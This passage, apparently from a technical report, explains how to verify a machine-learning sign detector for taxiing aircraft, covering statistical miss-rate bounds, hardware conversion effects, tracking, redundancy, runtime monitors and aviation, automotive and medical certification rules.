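For example, if 4% of images are disturbed and the network misses the sign in half of those, they add 2 percentage points to the overall miss rate. This leaves 10.4 of the permitted 12.4 points for all other misses. Pai proposes this split as future work and does not apply it to the sign detector.

The argument for a single probability is that a miss puts the crew in the same danger whatever caused it. With separate limits, a component could meet both and still miss more often than the safety target allows. A separate stability requirement can also lead developers to accept more misses overall, since the networks above that were easier to prove stable against larger changes were less accurate on ordinary images. Under a single limit, giving up that accuracy is worthwhile only if it reduces the total number of misses.

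The argument for a separate requirement is that some disturbances have no known frequency. Someone who sticks tape on a sign to deceive a network chooses when to do it, so we can't predict from past records how often it will happen. An average can also hide failures in a rare condition, such as the faded signs in the earlier example, although Pai's limit on missed signs can expose them if the condition lasts for whole encounters.

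Pai's approach is therefore better for weather, dirt and other disturbances whose frequency the developer can estimate, and perturbation tests can provide the miss rates it needs. Deliberate tampering still needs a separate requirement.

### Combining local guarantees with statistics

In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues proposed combining guarantees about small regions with statistics on how often inputs fall inside them. The developer records the network's internal values, for example just before its final layer, for many labelled inputs, then groups similar records and draws a box around each group. A box is positive if the network's answers for the inputs in it were right and negative if they were wrong. In use, a runtime monitor accepts an answer if the network's internal values fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one.

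The developer then calculates an upper limit on the error within each box and estimates how often future inputs will fall in one of the boxes. The limit is also statistical, because it is calculated from the samples in the box using Hoeffding's inequality or a similar method. A formal proof could replace it only if it showed that the answers were correct, but current proofs for camera images show only that the answers are stable.

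Bensalem and colleagues leave the combination of the two parts to later work, but a simple version would be:

failure rate ≤ Σ (share of inputs in the box × error limit for the box) + share of inputs outside the accepted boxes

Suppose 100 positive boxes contain 97% of the images with a sign, and a test with 1,000 new independent samples in each box finds no errors. The samples must be new because the developer drew the boxes around the old ones. For 95% confidence that all 100 limits hold, the upper limit on each box's error rate is about 0.76%. If every rejected image counts as a miss, the per-frame miss rate is at most 0.97 × 0.76% + 3%, or about 3.7%.

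This is well within the 12.4% limit, but a random sample of 100,000 images with a 3% miss rate would give a tighter bound of about 3.1%. The boxes are therefore no better than random testing for bounding the overall rate. Their advantage is that they give each accepted answer an error limit based on similar inputs, which a single average cannot do.

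## Verifying the whole chain on its real hardware

The sign detector's test results so far come from a model running on a developer's workstation. The aircraft runs a converted copy of that model on a different processor, with images from a real camera and a deadline for each warning. Any of these differences can change which signs the system misses, so the developer has to repeat much of the verification on the assembled system.

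### What changes between the workstation and the aircraft

Cima and colleagues estimate that a network detecting traffic in 12-megapixel images six times a second can need about 10 trillion operations per second. To fit such a workload onto an embedded computer, developers often remove parameters that contribute little (pruning) or store numbers less precisely (quantization).

An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. If a layer's outputs run from 0 to 25.5, the steps are 0.1 apart and 7.34 is rounded to 7.3. Developers usually set the range from a small set of sample images. If one unusual image produces a value of 255, the steps grow to 1 and 7.34 is rounded to 7. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, considers this the likely reason one object detector lost so much accuracy in 8-bit form. Its average precision fell from 0.42 to 0.24. For small objects, which would include a sign at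 85 metres, it fell by 77% to 85%.

Moving a model to a different processor can change individual answers even when accuracy stays the same. Shin ran one image classifier on several processors and compared its answers on 1,000 images. The processors agreed on every image when the classifier used ordinary 32-bit numbers. When it used 8-bit numbers, they agreed fully only if they used the same low-level integer routines, and otherwise differed on 3.5% to 4.2% of images. Accuracy hardly changed because the new errors and the new correct answers roughly cancelled out. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that two copies of a sign detector miss the same signs, though the percentage of differing answers may be quite different for a sign detector, since Shin's classifier had to choose among 1,000 classes.

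A failed conversion can also go unnoticed. One accelerator in the study ignored the quantization settings supplied with the model, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, even though the model compiled and ran without an error message. Another manufacturer's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is inconvenient but much safer.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition, even in ordinary decimal arithmetic. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, does not record the order of operations, and that graphics processors may switch between methods for the same calculation.

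Engineers mostly carry out formal proofs on workstations and servers. According to *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), the guarantees from these proofs can break when a model moves to other hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that an attacker could design a network to misbehave only in a particular deployment, which a proof about the idealised network would not reveal.

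How images are captured and prepared can affect a network's accuracy more than the precision of its arithmetic. In Shin's tests, resizing and cropping the images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the effect of quantization. If the aircraft's software swaps the red and blue channels, a red No Entry sign turns blue. If the camera sets its exposure for a bright sky, the sign may come out nearly black.

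### Comparing the two copies

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how to set a limit on the difference between the outputs of the original and converted models. Their example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its mean absolute error is 0.053 and the maximum allowed is 0.07, so the converted model must also meet the requirement if conversion changes no output by more than 0.017. They repeat this for each performance measure and use the smallest permitted difference, which is 0.008.

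On an embedded processor with 32-bit numbers, the largest difference over 4,288 samples was less than a millionth. In simulations of reduced precision, 16-bit and 14-bit integers passed, while 12-bit integers produced differences of up to 0.02 and failed. The comparison needs no labels, so a developer can run it on all the recorded data available. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may not contain the inputs that produce the largest differences.

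A tiny difference in score can change a detector's answer. If the confidence threshold is 0.5 and a sign's score drops from 0.501 to 0.499, the detector no longer reports the sign. The developer should therefore count changed answers as well as measure changed scores.

The most direct check is to run the whole test set on the aircraft's computer. Cima and colleagues favour measuring performance there if the developer cannot show that the conversion preserves a property. They warn that such computers are not designed to process large datasets. This is a minor obstacle for the sign detector, because 15,000 encounters of twelve images each would take five hours at ten images a second.

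A sensible order for the checks is:

1. Confirm that the aircraft runs the intended file, settings and processor. Shin found software that listed a graphics processor as available but quietly used the main processor, taking 11.8 milliseconds per image instead of 0.4.
2. Feed stored camera images into both systems and compare the numbers that reach the network. Any unexpected difference at this point comes from the pre-processing.
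3. Compare the two networks' outputs on those images, especially near the confidence threshold.
4. Run the full test set on the aircraft's computer and recalculate the error rates and their confidence bounds.
5. Point the installed camera at real signs from surveyed distances, because stored images bypass the lens, the mounting and the exposure control.
6. Measure the time from exposure to cockpit alert with the processor hot and all other software running.

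### A time budget from image to warning

At top taxiing speed, the aircraft takes about 1,220 milliseconds to travel from 85 metres to the last point at which a warning helps. In the worst case, confirmation depends on the twelfth image. A camera that takes ten images a second needs 1,100 milliseconds to get from the first image to the twelfth, and the wait for the first can add another 100. That leaves about 20 milliseconds for all the processing, which is probably too little. The following illustrative budget for the worst case therefore uses a camera that takes twelve images a second.

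| Step | Longest permitted time |
| --- | --- |
| Waiting for the first image after the sign comes into range | 83 ms |
| Eleven further image intervals | 917 ms |
| Exposing and reading out the last image | 30 ms |
| Transfer and pre-processing | 25 ms |
| Running the network | 60 ms |
| Copying the output and confirming the sign | 25 ms |
| Braking controller, flight warning system and sound | 50 ms |
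| **Total** | **1,190 ms** |

The time budget can be met only if the computer can prepare one image while the network processes another. Pre-processing, the network and confirmation together take 110 milliseconds per image, but a new image arrives every 83 milliseconds. If the computer finishes each image before starting the next, images queue up and the twelfth starts about 0.3 seconds late, a delay that a test on single images would not reveal.

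Timing the network alone can also be misleading. In one of Shin's tests, an object detector took 9 milliseconds to run and another 22 to copy its output to the main processor. One compiler avoided the accuracy loss in the detector that lost so much in 8-bit form by leaving most of the calculation on the main processor at full precision, but each image then took about a second. These are typical times, and the time budget must be based on worst-case ones. Cima and colleagues caution that a network with a variable number of outputs may not suit a hard time limit, so the timing test should include scenes crowded with signs.

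Delay also makes estimates wrong. If a distance estimate is 190 milliseconds old when the controller uses it, the aircraft has moved 2.9 metres closer, which uses more than half of the 5-metre tolerance derived earlier for overestimates. The controller can correct for this if each image carries an accurate time stamp.

### How tracking changes the errors

Many systems pass detections to a tracker, which links them over time. In the traffic detector that Cima and colleagues analysed for EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, a first detection creates a tentative track that the pilot does not see. Further detections confirm the track. If the network then misses the aircraft in a few images, the tracker extrapolates its movement. It deletes the track if no more detections arrive.

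A tracker removes brief false alarms and covers brief misses, but it adds delay and can prolong an error. Suppose another aircraft flying at 60 metres per second banks 30 degrees just as the network stops detecting it. A tracker that extrapolates a straight path will be off by about 11 metres after two seconds and about 70 metres after five. The developer therefore has to limit how long the tracker can extrapolate.

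Trackers also average out noise, but averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias. If single distance estimates have a standard deviation of 4 metres and independent errors, averaging twelve of them (after correcting for movement) reduces it to 1.2 metres. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to 2.9 metres. A tracker that assumes independence would still report 1.2 metres, so later stages would give the estimate far too much weight.

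Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which a slightly different image would correct, from errors in conditions that the training data covered poorly. Tracking helps with isolated errors, but poorly covered conditions can produce a long run of errors. In one demonstration, their network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, possibly because the helicopters in its training images had a similar triangular part below the rotor. A stationary cone can stay in view long enough to become a confirmed track. The system suppresses its output below 300 feet, which would hide many such mistakes, but the suppression can itself fail. The designers rate that failure as major because false alerts would distract the crew during take-off and landing.

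Testers need to score whole tracks on continuous recordings. Useful measures include the time taken to confirm a track, false tracks per hour, the number of lost tracks, and the error in the position predicted a few seconds ahead.

### The Tempe crash

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how a system can detect something in time and still fail to predict where it is going. A test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the automated driving system had recorded:

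| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
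| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to calculate a speed, so it often treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for positions to accumulate, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

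A test that checked only for detection would have scored the system well from 5.6 seconds before impact onwards. At 2.5 seconds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact. Under the system's braking limits (7 metres per second squared, building up at 5 metres per second cubed), it needed about 42 metres to stop. By this rough calculation, a correct prediction at that moment would have left about 0.3 seconds to spare.

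By 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay the company had added out of concern about false alarms. It did not alert the operator during that second. After that, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone, not the tracking flaw. The company later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid the collision.

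Developers can test for this flaw by replaying recorded crossings and deliberately changing the classifications. If a person is walking at 1.4 metres per second and the system predicts that they will stay still, the predicted position is wrong by 2.8 metres after two seconds, which is most of the width of a traffic lane. A limit on the error in predicted position would catch this even if the system detected the person in every image.

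### What a second channel buys

Adding a second detector, or channel, can reduce misses. Suppose two channels each miss 1% of signs and the system warns if either finds one. If their misses are independent, both channels miss the same sign once in 10,000 signs. But if 0.2% of situations cause both to fail, perhaps because glare covers the sign, both miss it at least 20 times in 10,000.

Outside those situations, each channel misses about 0.8% of signs, which brings the total to 2.06 in 1,000. A third channel with the same weakness would reduce it only to 2.00. The developer would do better to use a sensor that glare does not affect or a surveyed map of the airport's signs.

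Testing the channels separately does not reveal the common weakness, because each channel misses 1% of encounters with or without it. The tester has to run both channels on the same encounters and count joint misses. In 10,000 encounters, independent channels would produce about one joint miss, while channels with the common weakness would produce about 21. Demonstrating a joint miss rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss, the same number a single detector would need to meet that limit.

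The combined false alarm rate also depends on the rule. If either channel can trigger a warning and each raises false alarms in 1% of encounters without a sign, the pair raises them in up to 2%. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but raises the miss rate in this example to 1.8%, because a miss by either channel then suppresses the warning.

Independence also limits what we can conclude from an early analysis of rail obstacle detection. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) considered freight trains without staff on board. Their design uses three modules with two channels each, and falls back to a safe state unless all three modules agree. For a system using only cameras, they calculated a hazard rate below one per 10 million hours, which is acceptable for safety integrity level 3. The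 result applies only up to 120 km/h because they found no reliable published failure rates for higher speeds.

The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, which is doubtful for cameras looking at the same track through the same fog. The result is better read as what the design could achieve if developers first established independence. Peleska and colleagues also suggest adding other sensors, such as radar or infrared, which seems a more promising way to make failures independent. Requiring all three modules to agree that the track is clear also causes more unnecessary stops. If each module wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of cases, independently of the others, the train stops unnecessarily in about 3%.

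Running the same network on two different computers protects against a hardware fault, but both copies will make most of the same mistakes. They may also disagree for harmless reasons. At the 4% disagreement rate Shin measured, a safety check that compared ten images a second would report a mismatch about every 2.5 seconds. To reduce these mismatches, the designer can compare confirmed signs instead of single images, or use the same integer routines on both computers.

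### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor is a separate check that flags inputs or outputs the system should not trust. It can fail to flag a bad output (a miss) or flag a good one (a false alarm), so it needs its own requirements and tests.

| Monitor | What it checks | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODD check | Measured conditions, such as light, visibility and position | Operation outside the stated limits | An unusual sign in good weather |
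| Out-of-distribution detector | Whether an input resembles the development data | A dirty lens or an unfamiliar scene | A familiar-looking image that the network gets wrong |
| Uncertainty threshold | The uncertainty that the component reports | An ambiguous image | A confident error |

ODD checks are the easiest to verify because most of them compare a measurement with a limit. Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, list altitude, lighting, weather and a permitted area as possible checks for an aircraft. The measurements can still be wrong or too coarse. For example, an airport's reported visibility may not reflect a patch of fog on one taxiway.

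*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines such measurements with the model's uncertainty for a self-parking car. A Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of causes and effects, produces a confidence score for the current conditions. Accounting for conditions is sensible because the same output may deserve less trust in fog than on a clear day.

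They also use simulation results to refine the ODD limits automatically, and their example shows why someone has to review the refined limits. One rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another, under otherwise identical conditions, accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is light enough. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain is therefore both inside and outside the ODD. Several rules also set a maximum visibility but no minimum, so they would accept fog of any density.

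An out-of-distribution detector needs no such list of conditions, but it has to summarise the image first, because a 512-by-512 colour tile contains 786,432 values. Cima and colleagues describe simple summaries, such as brightness and contrast, and recommend calculating them for separate parts of the image, since glare can hide one corner of a well-lit scene. They also describe autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images. An autoencoder tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error can be used as a warning. However, an unfamiliar image does not necessarily lead to a wrong output, and a new terminal building could trigger the monitor even when the sign in front of it is clear.

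Uncertainty thresholds are easy to add if the component already reports its uncertainty, but they would not have reliably caught the failures in fog that Klushyn and colleagues found in 2026. Valentin and colleagues tested a consistency check on runway corners in 2025, and it did better on the errors they introduced. The two studies used different tasks and faults, so their results can't establish which monitor is best, but they are good reason to test a monitor on the failures of the particular component it protects.

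### Verifying the component and its monitor together

The figure that matters for safety is the rate of failures that the monitor lets through:

P(unflagged failure) = P(component fails) × P(monitor accepts, if the component fails)

The second probability has to come from the component's real failures. A monitor that detects 99% of artificially corrupted images may detect far fewer of the faded signs that the network misses. These invented results come from 10,000 independent encounters with a sign:

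| | Monitor flags | Monitor accepts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component fails to confirm the sign | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Component confirms the sign | 299 | 9,681 | 9,980 |

The component alone misses 20 signs in 10,000, ten times its limit of 2. The monitor flags all but one of these misses. That puts the observed rate of unflagged misses below the limit, but its 95% upper bound is 4.7 in 10,000, which is still above it. To show that the limit is met, the tester needs about as many encounters as for a component without a monitor.

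The monitor also makes the function unavailable in 318 encounters, or 3.2%. The rate may be much higher in bad weather. If 400 of the encounters are in fog and the monitor flags 250 of them, the function is unavailable in more than 60% of foggy encounters, when the crew probably need it most. The requirements should therefore limit unavailability in each important condition as well as overall.

Reporting a failure makes it less dangerous only if the crew or another system can respond in time. For a traffic detector that advises a pilot, Cima and colleagues rate a complete loss of the function as minor if the system alerts the crew. If it doesn't, they rate the loss as major when no other aircraft poses a threat and hazardous when one does. For a fully autonomous aircraft, they rate a loss in the presence of a threat as hazardous even if the system reports it, because other systems may not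 detect the threat in time.

They also argue that a monitor and a simple fallback cannot, in general, replace evidence about the component itself. Recognising an unsafe situation can be as hard as the original task, and even a perfect monitor does not make the component work more often. The fallback may also be unsafe. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, for example, but stopping on an active runway creates another hazard.

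When the fallback is a person, testers should also measure whether that person notices the monitor's alert and takes over in time, in the conditions that trigger it. The NTSB found that the operator in the Tempe crash had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the centre console and looked up only about a second before impact.

In fog, having the pilot look out of the window is a weak fallback for the sign detector, because the pilot also sees the sign late. Limiting taxi speed to 15 knots while the system is unavailable would help. With the same reaction time and braking, the aircraft would then need 28 metres to stop instead of 66, so the fallback would work wherever the crew can see the sign from at least 28 metres away.

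## What regulators and standards ask for

An aviation authority has to accept the evidence for the sign detector before an airline can use it. Regulators and standards bodies ask for records of how the developer built and checked the component, measurements of its performance, and a structured argument that uses both to support the claim that the system is safe. Most sectors use all three, but they differ in which they emphasize and in who sets the acceptance criteria.

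| Sector or method | Evidence with the most weight | Who sets the pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European aviation | Development process, including performance tests | Developer, from the safety target |
| US aviation | Measured properties of the finished component | Developer, in agreement with the regulator |
| International road-vehicle standards | Process and argument | Developer |
| US automatic braking rule | Track tests of the finished car | Regulator |
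| US medical devices | Clinical studies | Usually the developer, subject to the regulator's review |
| AMLAS, a safety-case method | Structured argument | Developer |

### EASA's learning assurance

Engineers develop ordinary aircraft systems in a V-shaped sequence. They write increasingly detailed requirements on the way down, then test the system against each level of requirements on the way back up. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* extends the V to a W. In the added steps, the developer collects data, trains the model and verifies it, then converts the model to run on the aircraft and verifies it again.

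EASA divides this work into numbered objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise many of them, and the main ones translate readily into tasks for the sign detector:

| Objectives | What the developer has to do | For the sign detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ODD | List distances, weather, light and camera positions |
| DA-04, DM-07, DM-08 | Set data quality requirements and check the data against them | Record each image's origin, check the labels and keep the datasets separate |
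| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | Measure misses and false alarms on new encounters |
| LM-04 | Quantify how well the model generalises | Calculate a confidence bound on the miss rate |
| LM-06 | Show that conversion does not degrade the model | Compare the workstation and aircraft copies |

LM-04 is probably the hardest to meet. Bounds calculated from training data are useless for large networks, as the earlier example of 77 billion images showed. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. For the sign detector, developers would have to rely almost entirely on testing. EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting its learning-assurance objectives.

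Developers have to qualify the training software only if they claim that the training process itself reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers them to rely on that claim as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. Similarly, EASA (2026) says that an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a developer could use an unqualified tool to label test images if people checked every label, but probably not if they checked only a sample.

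EASA also distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system operates from the ODD of the ML component, which can be narrower. For example, an aircraft may taxi in visibility of 100 metres even though the developer has shown the sign detector to work only in visibility of at least 200 metres. The rest of the system then has to recognise that the detector is outside its ODD and tell the crew. Occasionally the component's ODD is wider than the system's operating conditions, because training on data from outside those conditions can improve the model.

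Two grades determine which objectives apply. The assurance level reflects how severe a failure would be, and the AI level reflects how much the system does without a person. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement in real time. The sign warning is Level 1, but the system would probably be Level 2 if the braking controller also applied the brakes.

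EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none at assurance levels A or B. The sign detector qualifies when it advises the crew (level D) or triggers braking (level C), but not when it steers an aircraft that taxis by itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the exclusion of levels A and B to limited operating experience and the lack of accepted assurance methods. The exclusion also makes sense statistically, because testing cannot demonstrate the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures.

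### From guidance to rules

EASA can make its guidance binding on particular projects, although the guidance itself is not law. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is an EASA special condition, a requirement for a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover. It applies to smaller aeroplanes and requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the guidance.

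EASA is preparing general rules for AI. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The aviation news site AVweb reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

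EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper that contains its guidance on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The existing data objectives can't carry over unchanged to reinforcement learning, because it doesn't need a set of examples with correct answers.

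These additions should matter little to the developer of a sign detector. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 2, which already covers supervised learning for Levels 1 and 2.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has not issued a comparable set of detailed objectives. It handles novel designs through issue papers, in which it and the applicant agree on how to show compliance. Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser was an early example. Collins and the FAA chose it because the pilot makes the decision, so a failure would have little effect.

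Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network, its intended use and its operational design domain. The company also explained how it had collected the data and trained the model, and supplied test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out the agreed method of compliance for several equipment standards. The approval covers only the method, so a product must still be shown to comply with it.

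In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and provide evidence:

- precision, or how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data
- behaviour, both inside and outside the ODD
- expected error in use
- level of confidence, a statistical assessment of how good the output is
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
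- completeness of the data

Precision and sensitivity have different meanings here from the ones they have in object detection and medicine.

The FAA is concerned that the aviation industry's draft standard for machine learning emphasises the development process over the finished component. The concern is reasonable, because two developers can follow the same process with equal care and produce networks with very different miss rates, and only measurement would show the difference. But data leakage can inflate a measured score, and an assessor can rule out leakage only from records of how the developer collected and divided the data. The FAA and EASA therefore need much of the same evidence, even if they organise it differently.

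The case-by-case route lets a regulator learn from real projects before writing general rules, but the next developer may not know what the regulator will accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend publishing more detailed issue papers for common uses. They also warn that duplicate approval work in Europe and the United States could make some ML products uneconomic.

### A joint standard, still in draft

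To avoid this duplication, EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If both regulators recognise it, developers could follow one process for both, as they do with DO-178C.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a first issue limited to supervised models that do not change in service, at assurance level C or below. That issue leaves out information security and human factors. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026.

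It missed that date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 among the standards under development. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, *WG-114*, listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The target for the accompanying use cases is June 2027, so the first developers to apply the standard may have no official examples to follow.

The committee's 2025 presentation also leaves the meaning of "correct" unclear. It equates safety in machine learning with performance at stated thresholds, but also describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its statistical requirement, in which case a sign detector that misses 9% of images can be correct.

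### Which aviation systems have approval

Embraer's runway overrun awareness and alerting system warns pilots if the aircraft may not be able to stop on the available runway, but it cannot operate the controls. It uses frozen multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. In December 2025, when the system was approved, Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, announced a special condition for AI in aircraft.

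EASA has since approved Embraer's overrun system for the E2 airliner (Donald, *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*, July 2026). It probably approved the same networks, but this is not certain because the article mentions predictive algorithms but not neural networks, and ANAC does not name the aircraft model.

Daedalean's traffic detector, the basis of the system that Cima and colleagues analysed, was still awaiting certification in autumn 2025. According to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, the detector had passed two of four audits in a joint process with the FAA and EASA, and the third was due to begin that summer. Destinus, a maker of uncrewed aircraft, had announced that it would acquire Daedalean.

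In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve overrun alerting before traffic detection. That order makes sense because overrun alerting may be easier to verify. ANAC explains that Embraer chose neural networks for this function because they calculate quickly and need little memory, which suggests that they replace a slower conventional calculation. If so, Embraer could check the networks' outputs against that calculation, as Collins can with its cruise-level adviser, but a traffic detector has no such reference.

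### Road vehicles

International standards divide the hazards of a car's electronics and software by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a pedestrian detector's weights. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. It applies to a detector that overlooks people in dark clothing, and would apply to the Tempe car's tracking software, which discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions by design.

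ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and to find the unknown ones. The search for unknown ones has no obvious end, for the same reason that nobody can prove a list of operating conditions complete.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds AI-specific guidance on matters such as datasets, training and monitoring, and calls for an argument that ties the evidence together. None of the three standards gives a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. ISO 26262 does give numerical targets for random hardware failures, the strictest being one in 100 million hours, but these targets don't cover a network's mistakes.

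The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, works very differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road safety regulator, issued it in 2024. It sets no requirements for training data or network design. Instead, a car has to avoid hitting dummy vehicles and pedestrians on a test track. The main tests are:

| Test | Speed of the car | Requirement |
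| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | 10–80 km/h | No contact |
| Stopped vehicle ahead, driver brakes too gently | 70–100 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crossing from the right, in daylight or darkness | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Child running out from behind parked cars, in daylight | 10–50 km/h | No contact |
| Adult walking ahead in the car's path, in daylight or darkness | 10–65 km/h | No contact |
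| Steel plate on the road, or a gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | No substantial unnecessary braking |

Other tests use a slower vehicle and one that brakes. The track must be dry, with no rain or fog. Light levels must be at least 2,000 lux for daylight tests and no more than 0.2 lux for darkness tests.

The rule, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, applies to nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, had argued that the no-contact requirement was practically impossible to meet with available technology, and it challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

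A track test has the advantage of checking the whole chain from sensing to braking. A late image, a slow computer or weak brakes can each cause a collision with the dummy, even when the detector scores well. The test also applies the same standard to every manufacturer.

However, passing the rule's tests is weak statistical evidence. Thirty independent runs without a collision would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate in the tested conditions is below about 10%. They would not show how well the system works in rain or around people in wheelchairs. The false-alarm tests use only two scenes, so a car that brakes needlessly once every 10,000 kilometres would probably pass them. The rule is best seen as a minimum that developers must meet in addition to doing the work the ISO standards describe.

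### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a detection device largely by its clinical results. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly classifies as negative. The hypothetical sign detector in the first section has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Precision falls as a condition becomes rarer, but rarity alone does not lower sensitivity or specificity.

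Even if these figures are excellent, a device that assists doctors may not improve their decisions, because they may ignore it or it may find only what they would have found anyway. The FDA therefore often relies on reader studies, in which doctors judge the same cases with and without the device. Researchers compare both sets of decisions with a reference answer, such as a biopsy result.

DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in January 2024, is a useful example. A primary care doctor holds it against a suspicious mole or other skin lesion, and an algorithm classifies the light that the skin reflects. In the main study, it had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%. For the 1,579 lesions in the study, those percentages correspond to these numbers:

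| | Device advises investigation | Device does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin cancer | 214 | 10 | 224 |
| No skin cancer | 1,075 | 280 | 1,355 |

Five out of six warnings were false alarms. That rate would be intolerable in a cockpit, but here a false alarm usually leads to a referral or a biopsy, while a miss can delay cancer treatment. Doctors are also meant to use the device only on lesions that already worry them. When the device did not advise investigation, it was right in 97% of cases, but that figure is high partly because 86% of all the lesions were harmless.

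The reader study provides better evidence of the benefit. With the device's results, 108 doctors missed 9% of cancers instead of 18%, although they also referred more harmless lesions. Aviation could test the sign warning the same way, by having crews taxi in a simulator with and without the warning. This would measure how many more signs crews notice because of the warning, which the detector's miss rate alone does not show.

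### Safety cases and the AMLAS method

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a stated context. Developers use safety cases in fields such as nuclear power, air traffic control and medical devices. AMLAS, the method that Paterson and colleagues describe, produces one for an ML component in six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its environment and the safety requirements allocated to it.
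2. Translate those requirements into ones that developers can test on a model.
3. Specify and check the data for training, internal testing and final verification.
4. Justify how the developer trained and selected the model.
5. Verify the model on data that the developer did not use to build it.
6. Show that the component still meets the safety requirements inside the complete system.

The developer presents the argument as a diagram, which divides a broad claim at the top into narrower ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence. Assumptions appear beside the claims they affect. For the sign detector, one assumption would be that an aircraft passes two signs per flight. If an airline flies to an airport with six signs on the usual route, a reviewer can see which claims no longer hold.

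Paterson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car's stop-sign detector. They give it three safety requirements:

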